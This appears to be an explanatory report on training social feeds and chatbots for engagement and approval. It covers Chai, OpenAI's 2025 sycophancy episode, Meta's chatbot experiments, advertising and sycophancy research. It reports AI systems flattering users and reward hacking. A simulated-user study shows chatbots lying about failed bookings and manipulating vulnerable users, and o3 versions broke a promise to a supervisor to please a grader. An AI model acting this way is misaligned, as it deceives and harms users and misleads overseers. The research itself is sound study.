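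The six-month trial found no effect on wellbeing, but people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. News is often unpleasant, and both rankers added posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow. Although Add News made the platforms less pleasant to use, it was one of the two rankers that clearly reduced polarisation.

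Companies have had similar results. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its change to "meaningful social interactions". It found no difference in general wellbeing between people with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. Ranking changes usually move broad measures like this by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

Effects this small are hard to detect. A simple comparison would need about 17,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding an improvement of 0.03 standard deviations. Quitting Facebook for five weeks improved people's emotional state by only 0.06 standard deviations, so a modest change to the feed is unlikely to do much more. A trial with a few thousand people can therefore rule out a large average benefit, but not a small one.

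Changing a feed, like leaving an app, can have a small effect on average but a larger one on a few people. YouTube has described a change aimed at the 5% of users who saw the most "unhealthy" content, with success depending on what those users saw rather than on the average. Seeing fewer diet videos could matter a great deal to someone with an eating disorder, even if most people wouldn't notice.

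### Creators and friends

Like any A/B test of ranking, these trials all changed the feed for only some users, so people who post had little reason to write differently. If a test covers 1% of users, someone with 10,000 followers would have only about 100 of those followers in the test.

Changing one person's feed can also affect their friends, which complicates the comparison. Someone who gets a dull feed may comment less, and their friends may then post less because they receive fewer comments. Because some of those friends are in the comparison group, activity falls in both groups, and the difference between them understates the effect of the change. The date-ordered trials have this problem because they measured viewers but not the people whose posts those viewers stopped seeing.

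Stray and colleagues expect that their rankers would reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopted them. Less polarised users tend to share less polarising posts, which would improve their friends' feeds, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more constructively. This is plausible, but people who post can respond in ways the designers didn't intend, as some publishers and political parties did to Facebook's 2018 formula. A ranker that rewards signs of compassion and curiosity would give people a reason to fake them. The extensions mostly promoted posts written for the old ranking, and nobody yet had a reason to game the new one.

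## 2023 to 2026: chatbots trained on engagement

When a feed starts to reward a different kind of post, the people who write posts need time to notice. A chatbot company can change the replies directly by training the model on how users react.

That program is a language model, which writes text one word or part of a word at a time. It chooses each piece partly at random, so the same message can get different replies. To make good replies more likely, companies usually have the model write several and use a second program, called a reward model, to score them. Companies can then send the user the highest-scoring reply, or use a form of reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to write high-scoring replies.

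The reward model has to learn its scores from people. In the usual method, paid raters compare two replies and choose the better one. A standard formula turns the two scores into a prediction of their choice:

probability that raters choose A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

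A company can also train a reward model on what users do, such as whether they reply, tap a thumbs-up or come back the next day. The reward model then does much the same job as the ranker in a feed. Data on user behaviour is free and abundant, and it comes from the product's own users, whose tastes may differ from those of paid raters. But as on a feed, what users do is a proxy for what they value.

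Using a reward model to choose among draft replies can change a chatbot's behaviour a great deal, even if the language model stays the same. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's drafts end with a personal question, and the reward model always scores those highest. The user would see such a question 20% of the time if the chatbot writes one draft, 59% of the time if it writes four (1 − 0.8⁴), and 97% of the time if it writes sixteen.

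### Chai: longer conversations and returning users

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used its customers' behaviour to choose replies. The researchers started with a small language model further trained on novels, because training it on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They also had 50 million conversation excerpts, each ending with a chatbot reply and paired with a record of what the user did next.

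They made several kinds of label from these records. One marked a reply as good if the user carried on talking. Another marked it as good if the user didn't press the button to get a different reply. A third used the star ratings that the app sometimes requested. The chatbot then wrote four drafts for each message, and users saw only the one with the highest score.

In short tests, a reward model trained on 12 million examples of whether people continued chatting made conversations 51% longer. The largest reported gain was 70%. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain. Writing 16 draft replies instead of four also helped, but it takes four times as much computing, which can delay replies. Adding one second to the wait shortened conversations by 3%.

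The researchers then followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days and compared each group with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that raised retention by 30% made conversations about 17% longer, not 70%. The label that lengthened conversations most also did least for retention. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two rows is probably real. This pattern fits the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which content can prolong a visit without making it more worthwhile. A user who asks for a different reply is complaining, and a chatbot that draws fewer complaints may give people a better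 reason to return.

Low star ratings also appear to be useful training data. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings, the maximum, had almost no effect on conversation length, since 84% of ratings were four stars. A model trained to predict whether a reply would get at least two stars made conversations 8.7% longer.

Irvine and colleagues treat engagement and entertainment as the purpose of a social chatbot. They didn't ask whether users were glad they had spent the extra time, or what they would otherwise have done with it.

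### ChatGPT and the thumbs-up

Chai's reward model only chose among drafts, but in April 2025 OpenAI used user feedback to train the language model itself, as it explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company already trained ChatGPT with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. In an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

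The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

According to OpenAI, the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.7. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.5, the honest reply has the higher total, 1.00 to 0.95. At a weight of 1, the flattering reply does, 1.3 to 1.2. The main signal still scores the honest reply 0.2 higher, but the thumbs signal now outweighs that difference.

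The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not have been the only cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations, and the company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

Before the launch, the company's automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests that decided whether to launch measured sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the good test results than to the testers' impressions, and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

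The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, training on those ratings produces more flattery, and a test that counts the ratings shows an improvement. The testers used a different standard. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the A/B results are good, and that it is adding tests for sycophancy.

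### What reporters learned about return rates

OpenAI's account mentions "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but not which ones. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They write that the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. Four employees told them that one candidate for the update, known inside the company as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back every day.

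The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user, but OpenAI released it anyway. Staff who investigated afterwards concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, which matches the company's published account.

The rollback may have solved only part of the problem. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. This count can't show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, or whether training on user feedback contributed.

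### What happens as the weight increases

OpenAI didn't publish the weight it gave to the thumbs signal or test results for different weights. Researchers at Meta published both for a similar signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a reply with a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but a different weight on hearts. In a live test, each version answered at least a million messages.

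| Weight of hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means that about 128 replies in every 100,000 got a heart, up from 100. The company was therefore changing every conversation based on a reaction that only about one reply in 1,000 receives.

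People often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. Training therefore favoured farewells, including some in the middle of a conversation. In one example, the version with the highest weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

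Training on hearts thus tended to end conversations, while training on Chai's label tended to prolong them. Both companies were optimising engagement, but how such a chatbot behaves depends on which reaction the company counted and when people tend to give it.

The results also fit the OpenAI case in some ways. The models trained on hearts became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Users rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, even when it is right to refuse, so the heart signal worked against the safety signal. Meta's researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. But that correlation doesn't show that a chatbot that gets more hearts will bring more people back.

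### CharacterFlywheel: fifteen versions of a social chatbot

The most detailed public account of training a chatbot for engagement also comes from Meta. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their stated goal is to increase users' engagement. Starting from Llama 3.1, one of Meta's general-purpose models, they made 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. They developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight afterwards.

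Each version went through a similar cycle. Meta collected conversations with the current model from its own testers and, after the launch, from the public. It removed private or unsafe material and paid people to judge which of two replies was more engaging. It trained reward models on those judgements and used these models to train the next version. After checking that version on stored conversations, it ran a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each group.

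The main reward therefore came from paid raters rather than users' behaviour, but the raters judged how engaging a reply was, so the goal was the same. Their judgements are hard to predict. A reward model that Meta had trained on earlier batches matched raters' judgements on new live chats only 50% to 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. This is one reason Meta kept retraining it.

The A/B tests measured engagement in two ways:

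breadth = the share of periods in which a user was active, averaged over everyone in the group

depth = total engagement ÷ number of users with any engagement

The paper does not specify whether depth counts messages, minutes or something else. If it counts messages per person, and 20 people send 800 in a week, depth is 40. Suppose a new version then drives away five people who sent only four messages each. The other 15 still send 780, so depth rises to 52 although nobody is sending more messages. Breadth would fall, so it helps to report both.

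Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased both breadth and depth. Version 14 had the largest increase in breadth, 8.8%, and increased depth by 11.2%. The largest increase in depth, 19.4%, came from a different version. Version 11 increased depth by 18.2% and breadth by 4.5%.

Letting users ask a character for an image raised breadth by 1.7%. The next version also let the model send images unprompted, and breadth rose by another 2.1%, though that version included other improvements. An unrequested image is a small surprise, like those feeds constantly provide, but nobody tested whether surprise explained the increase.

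The model also got much better at staying in character. Its rate of breaking a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. It got worse at other tasks, though that may matter little to people chatting with fictional characters. Version 7 scored 50.5% on hard mathematics problems, compared with 68% for the Llama model it came from, and its score on one programming test fell from 86% to 66.6%.

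### Why version 12 failed

Before releasing a version, Meta calculated how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the previous version's reply to the same message. This win rate was usually 50% to 65% for successful versions. On conversations from the public, version 12 had a win rate of 70.7%, which looked like the biggest improvement yet. But in the A/B test, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed (+0.05%).

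Nie and colleagues blame overfitting. A reward model learns from replies that raters have already seen, and its scores are most reliable for similar replies. Reinforcement learning keeps pushing the language model towards the highest-scoring replies, so the language model can end up producing unfamiliar ones that the reward model scores too highly. Ranking posts on a feed carries a similar risk.

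There had been a warning in the conversations from Meta's own testers, where version 12 won only 43.7% of the time. It had become worse by that measure while seeming to get much better by the other. Many more of its replies also had emojis, which the researchers think made the model sound formulaic. Emojis can't be the whole explanation, because their use had also jumped in version 11, which did very well.

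After this, Meta aimed for a win rate of about 60%, treated anything above 65% as a danger sign and watched for disagreement between the two measures. The next three versions raised engagement again. The rule is useful to any company that trains on a reward model, but it protects engagement. Meta noticed the problem because people talked to version 12 less. If a version had flattered users and they had talked to it more, as seems to have happened with ChatGPT, Meta would not have counted it as a failure under this rule.

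### Why Meta kept user signals out of direct training

Meta also trained reward models to predict whether users would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or comment on the reply. In a small study, the predictions for continuing and for a thumbs-up agreed well with raters' judgements. The researchers still decided not to use them as rewards in reinforcement learning, partly because of version 12 and partly because of four biases they had found.

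| What the data contained | What training on it could favour |
|---|---|
| People skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a useful question, and give it to the final answer | Long answers instead of questions that clear up what the user wants |
| People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end, when the chatbot is thanking them and saying good night | Flattery and goodbyes |
| Some uses, such as romantic role-play and making images, have very different shares of positive reactions | Scores based on the topic instead of the reply |
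| A reaction can reflect how the user already felt earlier in the conversation | Scores based on the user's mood instead of the reply |

Han and colleagues found the second bias in heart reactions, and Nie and colleagues connect it to the sycophancy in ChatGPT. None of the four biases requires users to want flattery. For example, someone may tap the thumbs-up on "have a good night" because the chatbot solved their problem five minutes earlier, and the reward model then learns to score that farewell highly.

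Meta still used its predictions of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up as extra scores when it picked replies for the next version to imitate. This changes the language model less aggressively than reinforcement learning, because the company picks from a limited set of drafts. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model keeps writing new replies and moving towards the ones that score best, so a small error in the reward can grow over many rounds.

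Correcting the reward isn't always enough either. In one experiment, Meta hid all emojis from the reward model so that they couldn't raise a reply's score. The average number of emojis in a reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the language model was copying the style of the earlier messages in each conversation.

The paper's main results cover engagement and how well the model follows a character's instructions. The company also tracked safety violations, needless refusals and preachy replies, which all describe the chatbot's behaviour. None of the main results measures whether people who talked to the chatbot more were less lonely, slept worse or wished they had stopped earlier.

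### What companies say they optimise for

Meta's researchers describe engagement as the target for its social characters, and Chai's do the same for its app. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added break reminders for long sessions. It also said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows ChatGPT is useful.

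That last step is the revealed-preference assumption again, applied to visits instead of minutes. Return visits are a better measure than time spent for a tool like this, since a quick answer saves time and may well bring someone back. But a person who depends on a chatbot for reassurance also returns every day.

Reports from inside OpenAI suggest that return visits matter a great deal to the company. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less likely to validate whatever users said, and some of them found it cold. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" that October and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

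In December 2025 Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). The article reports that training GPT-4o on such feedback had increased daily users by far more than a typical update, and that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects. His instruction is compatible with OpenAI's public statement that it doesn't aim for time spent, but it shows that the company still saw user feedback as a way to grow.

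Anthropic, which had developed a test for sycophancy by 2022, takes a similar public position on attention. In its January 2026 constitution for its model Claude, it wrote that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. Unlike X, which has published the weights for its feed, AI companies rarely publish the weights of their reward signals, so outsiders can't easily check such statements.

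### Subscriptions and advertising

Chatbot companies have had less reason than social media companies to want long sessions. They pay for the computing power behind every reply, and a flat monthly fee doesn't rise with use. They do want subscribers to renew, but may prefer those who value the product highly and use it little.

With advertising, a longer conversation becomes profitable if the ads next to a reply earn more than the reply costs. In October 2024 Altman said that ads put a company's incentives somewhat at odds with its users' and called them a "last resort", according to Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a last resort business model* (2026). OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026, for adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. More expensive plans have no ads.

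In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations and that it would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The ads are labelled and appear below an answer. OpenAI matches them to the topic of the conversation and, unless the user turns this off, to past chats. The program that picks the ads runs separately from the one that writes replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

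This separation makes it harder for an advertiser to buy a favourable answer, but OpenAI still has an incentive to increase the number of conversations, since each one offers another place for an ad. The promise about time spent does address that incentive, but only for as long as the company keeps it. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that people on the free plan can refuse ads if they accept fewer free messages a day, which suggests that messages were still a cost to OpenAI when the test began. A social media company would have little reason to offer a shorter feed in exchange for fewer ads.

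ChatGPT's ad business has grown quickly. At the end of August 2026, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, with more than a billion people using ChatGPT each week. That is less than a dollar per user, while a Go subscriber pays $96 a year. It was about 2.5% of the company's revenue, based on the figure of roughly $40 billion a year in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). By October more than 100,000 advertisers were using the service, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that in early December the company's finance chief put the rate at $3 billion after a surge around Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday season.

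Ads are still a small part of OpenAI's income, and subscriptions and business customers give it other reasons to make ChatGPT useful. The pressure to prolong conversations would grow if ads came to pay for most of the service, as they do on social media. Some of that pressure would remain even without ads. Chai's researchers wanted longer conversations because they expected them to bring users back, and any consumer app needs returning users.

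### Feeds of AI-generated video

In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes and OpenAI launched the Sora app, each with a feed of short videos made with AI. Such a feed could in principle combine the two methods of optimising engagement, by ranking videos for each viewer, as an ordinary feed does with clips people have already made, and by training the model that makes the videos on what viewers watch.

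OpenAI soon gave its feed a lower priority. In December 2025, Altman told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT and pause work on Sora for eight weeks, Schechner and colleagues report. By August 2026 the company was winding the app down along with other side projects in an effort to catch up with Anthropic, according to eWeek. This was a decision about where to spend money and staff, so it is weak evidence about whether generated videos hold people's attention better than filmed ones.

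## 2024 to 2026: whether training on approval produces manipulation or dependence

After OpenAI trained ChatGPT on thumbs-up ratings, its flattery was obvious enough for testers and users to notice. A chatbot that manipulated only the people who rewarded manipulation would be much harder to spot. Letting a chatbot learn this from real users would be expensive and probably unethical, so researchers have used simulated users.

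### Learning to manipulate simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with a chatbot built on a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training. A second language model played the users and judged how satisfied each would be. In every round, the researchers selected conversations with especially good or bad feedback and trained the chatbot to write more like the good ones and less like the bad ones. The updated chatbot then talked to more simulated users.

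| Setting | What users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a problem, such as drug use | Support for what they already wanted to do | To encourage harmful behaviour |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the failure, which they couldn't see | To say that the booking had worked, or to talk them out of it |
| Asking whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
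| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had almost always behaved well. Larger models from Google learned it too.

This result depends on how the researchers simulated the feedback. Many real people who confide in a chatbot about drug use would prefer an honest reply. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the first setting with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and kept giving everyone else sensible advice.

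A hypothetical example shows how training on approval can reward manipulation even when few users are vulnerable to it. Suppose 80% of independent users and 30% of vulnerable users give sensible advice a thumbs-up, while 5% of independent users and 90% of vulnerable users give one to harmful encouragement. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a chatbot that gives everyone sensible advice gets 79 thumbs-ups per 100 conversations, and one that encourages everyone gets about 7. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart gets 80.2 by encouraging only the vulnerable users and giving everyone else sensible advice. The extra 1.2 thumbs-ups come entirely from harming vulnerable users, and the reward includes no penalty for that harm.

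In the experiment, each conversation came with a description of the user, and the descriptions of vulnerable users included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot still learned to target these users when the researchers removed the hints, so other differences between the descriptions were enough to identify them.

Two attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training data did little, even when it made up 75% of the total. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead discouraged people from travelling, with remarks such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" Such advice may be harder for a traveller to notice as manipulation than a missing ticket, which they would eventually discover.

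Standard tests also missed much of the problem. On benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the manipulative models often scored about the same as the original, and the model that targeted 2% of users showed no difference. Adding safety data improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. When the researchers let a model write out its reasoning before replying, what it wrote almost always justified bad advice as good for the user. That text may not reflect how the model produced its reply, so it is weak evidence of intent.

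The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not that any company's chatbot has learned it. Real chatbots rarely start with a description of the user's character, though a memory of past conversations could provide similar clues. The manipulation was also short-term, since it was rewarded within one or two exchanges. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was unstable and didn't make the chatbot noticeably more harmful. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others from the same year as partial support from real people. In that study, training on human judgements led models to mislead their human judges on factual and coding questions.

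### When training amplifies agreement

Sycophancy is milder and much more common than manipulation. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human preferences makes sycophancy worse. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training a chatbot with a reward model.

Suppose a user states a false belief. Some of the replies the model might give agree with it, and the others correct it. In an idealised version of the training, the probability of each reply is multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the training, and all the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. Agreement becomes more common exactly when:

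average of e^(βr) over agreeing replies > average of e^(βr) over correcting replies

Each average weights each reply by how often the model gave it before training. If the training is weak, the condition is that agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

For example, suppose the model agrees 20% of the time, and every agreeing reply gets a reward of 1 while every correcting reply gets 0.5. With β = 2, agreement rises to 40%, and with β = 4 it rises to 65%. The difference in reward is the same in both cases, but stronger training changes the model's behaviour more.

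Stronger training can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose correcting replies still score 0.5, but nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth scores 3, perhaps because it is unusually charming. Agreeing replies now average 0.3, less than correcting replies. With β = 0.2, agreement falls slightly, from 20% to 19.7%. With β = 2, it rises to 79%, because the training concentrates on the few replies with very high scores. A company that checked its model after a little training would be misled about the effect of further training.

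If the model almost never agrees with a particular false claim, training has little agreement to amplify. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect less sycophancy on questions where the model stays confident whatever the user thinks.

The preference for agreement has to come from the reward model, which learns it from human comparisons. Raters can favour agreement in most comparisons without the reward model learning to prefer it overall. Suppose they choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, because the agreeing reply there is very bad. The standard formula converts these percentages into score differences of about +0.2 and −4.6. The average across all ten comparisons is −0.28, so the reward model favours correction overall.

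To see how often real reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers added a mistaken suggestion from the user to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several drafts and send the one with the highest score. As the number of drafts increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the rest.

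So the same reward model can make a chatbot more sycophantic on some questions and more truthful on others. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for replies that agree with a false belief by just enough to stop agreement from rising. In the first example above, the penalty would be 0.5. They haven't tested the method on a chatbot, and it requires a program that can reliably detect agreement, including implied agreement.

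### How much do people prefer agreement?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tested directly whether people prefer supportive chatbot replies, using three collections of human choices between replies. A language model rated how strongly each reply supported the user and whether the user's claim deserved support. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more supportive reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less supportive one.

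| Who chose between the replies | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers acting as users (HH-RLHF) | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Visitors to a public site for comparing chatbots (Chatbot Arena) | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| People in five countries, in a study of diverse values (Community Alignment) | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference for support also appears when support is justified, such as when someone states a fact correctly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data is only weak evidence that human feedback broadly teaches models to flatter.

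However, the Chatbot Arena result for invalid moral claims is a reason for concern. Its visitors were using chatbots for their own purposes, so their votes resemble a thumbs-up in an app more closely than the crowdworkers' choices do. They favoured supportive replies most strongly in one of the categories where support does the most harm. Even a weak preference can have a large effect after heavy training, as Shapira's model shows.

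The Meta researchers found two other sources of sycophancy. One is the instructions given to the language models that companies increasingly use instead of people to grade replies. These instructions may favour qualities like empathy. When the researchers trained a small model using grading instructions that emphasised such qualities, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the instructions played them down. They deliberately chose qualities likely to have this effect.

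The largest increase came from personalisation. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before their question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, with no further training. A conversation containing personal details had a similar effect, even when the details belonged to someone else. A company that removes user ratings from its training could therefore still make its chatbot more sycophantic by adding a memory feature.

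### Models that learn what their grader rewards

A chatbot might learn habits that happen to earn rewards, such as opening with praise. It might instead learn to work out what the person or system scoring its replies favours, and adapt to that. The second possibility is more worrying because the model could then do the same in situations that never came up in training.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning. The researchers trained one copy of each version on invented articles and textbooks which said that the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.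 A model that ignored its grader should not become more dishonest just because the documents said that the grader rewarded dishonesty.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then couldn't finish the task without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
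| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same trend appeared in tests of programming style, which didn't involve honesty. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership. Their choices between users and leadership changed much less, so they hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

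These versions of o3 had no safety training, and OpenAI trained them for capability rather than user approval. The strength of the trend also varied between tests. Applying the result to chatbots trained on thumbs-up ratings is therefore an inference, but a plausible one. Users grade these chatbots, so if one learned to pursue whatever its grader rewards, it could look for new ways to please each person, as the chatbot in Williams's simulation did. It would also have a reason to behave well whenever it seemed to be facing a safety test.

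### Flattery or tact?

Sycophancy is hard to measure because a considerate reply can look like a flattering one. If someone asks a chatbot about a poem they love, the reply "I see why you like it, but I think it has serious flaws" acknowledges their view without agreeing with it. Psychologists call this conversational receptiveness, and it tends to make disagreements go better.

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, found that common sycophancy tests penalise receptiveness. They studied replies on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, including only replies that said they were. Some tests count signs of "social sycophancy", such as validating feelings, being indirect or sounding positive. Replies with more of these signs were also more receptive (correlation 0.64). The researchers then had a language model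 rewrite human replies to be more receptive without changing the verdict, which it managed in 97.9% of cases. The rewritten replies got much higher sycophancy scores.

In one experiment, 200 participants rated the receptive versions of human replies 1.5 points better on a seven-point scale. For chatbot replies, the improvement was only 0.13 points, perhaps because those were already fairly polite. Participants also thought the person asking would be more likely to listen to a receptive reply. A company that trained its chatbot to score well on such a test could make it ruder without making it more honest.

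The objection applies much less to tests of substance, such as whether a chatbot drops a correct answer under pressure. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a broader measure, which the company used on its own product. A classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, spoke frankly and gave praise in proportion to merit. The company applied it to about 38,000 conversations from March and April in which people asked what to do in their own lives.

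Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Users pushed back most often about relationships, where Claude also usually had only the user's account.

Anthropic then created practice conversations about relationships in which users pushed back in similar ways, and used another copy of Claude to grade the replies. When continuing real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. Anthropic can't tell how much of this came from the new training data, because other things also changed between the models. The absolute rates may be off, because an older Claude model did the classifying. But the improvement suggests that sycophancy isn't an unavoidable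 result of making a chatbot helpful.

### What agreeable advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. On 2,000 posts from the same Reddit forum where readers had judged the author to be in the wrong, the models sided with the author 51% of the time. This is much higher than Anthropic's 9%, but Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where agreement was probably mistaken, so the posts don't represent typical conversations. The measure counts only explicit endorsement of the user's actions, so tact alone shouldn't raise it much.

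Two experiments followed. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict and imagined that a chatbot had given them either a sycophantic reply or one that sided with the Reddit readers. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots over eight rounds. Participants in both experiments answered on scales from 1 to 7.

| Difference between the sycophantic and the other version | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
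|---|---|---|
| How right people thought they were | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for people's own conflicts, which they knew much more about than a chatbot did. Even so, one short conversation with the more agreeable chatbot left people 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends than a conversation with the less agreeable one. Everyone in the second experiment talked to a chatbot, so part of the gap may exist because the less agreeable one persuaded people that they were partly at fault. The researchers also measured people's intentions, not whether they later apologised.

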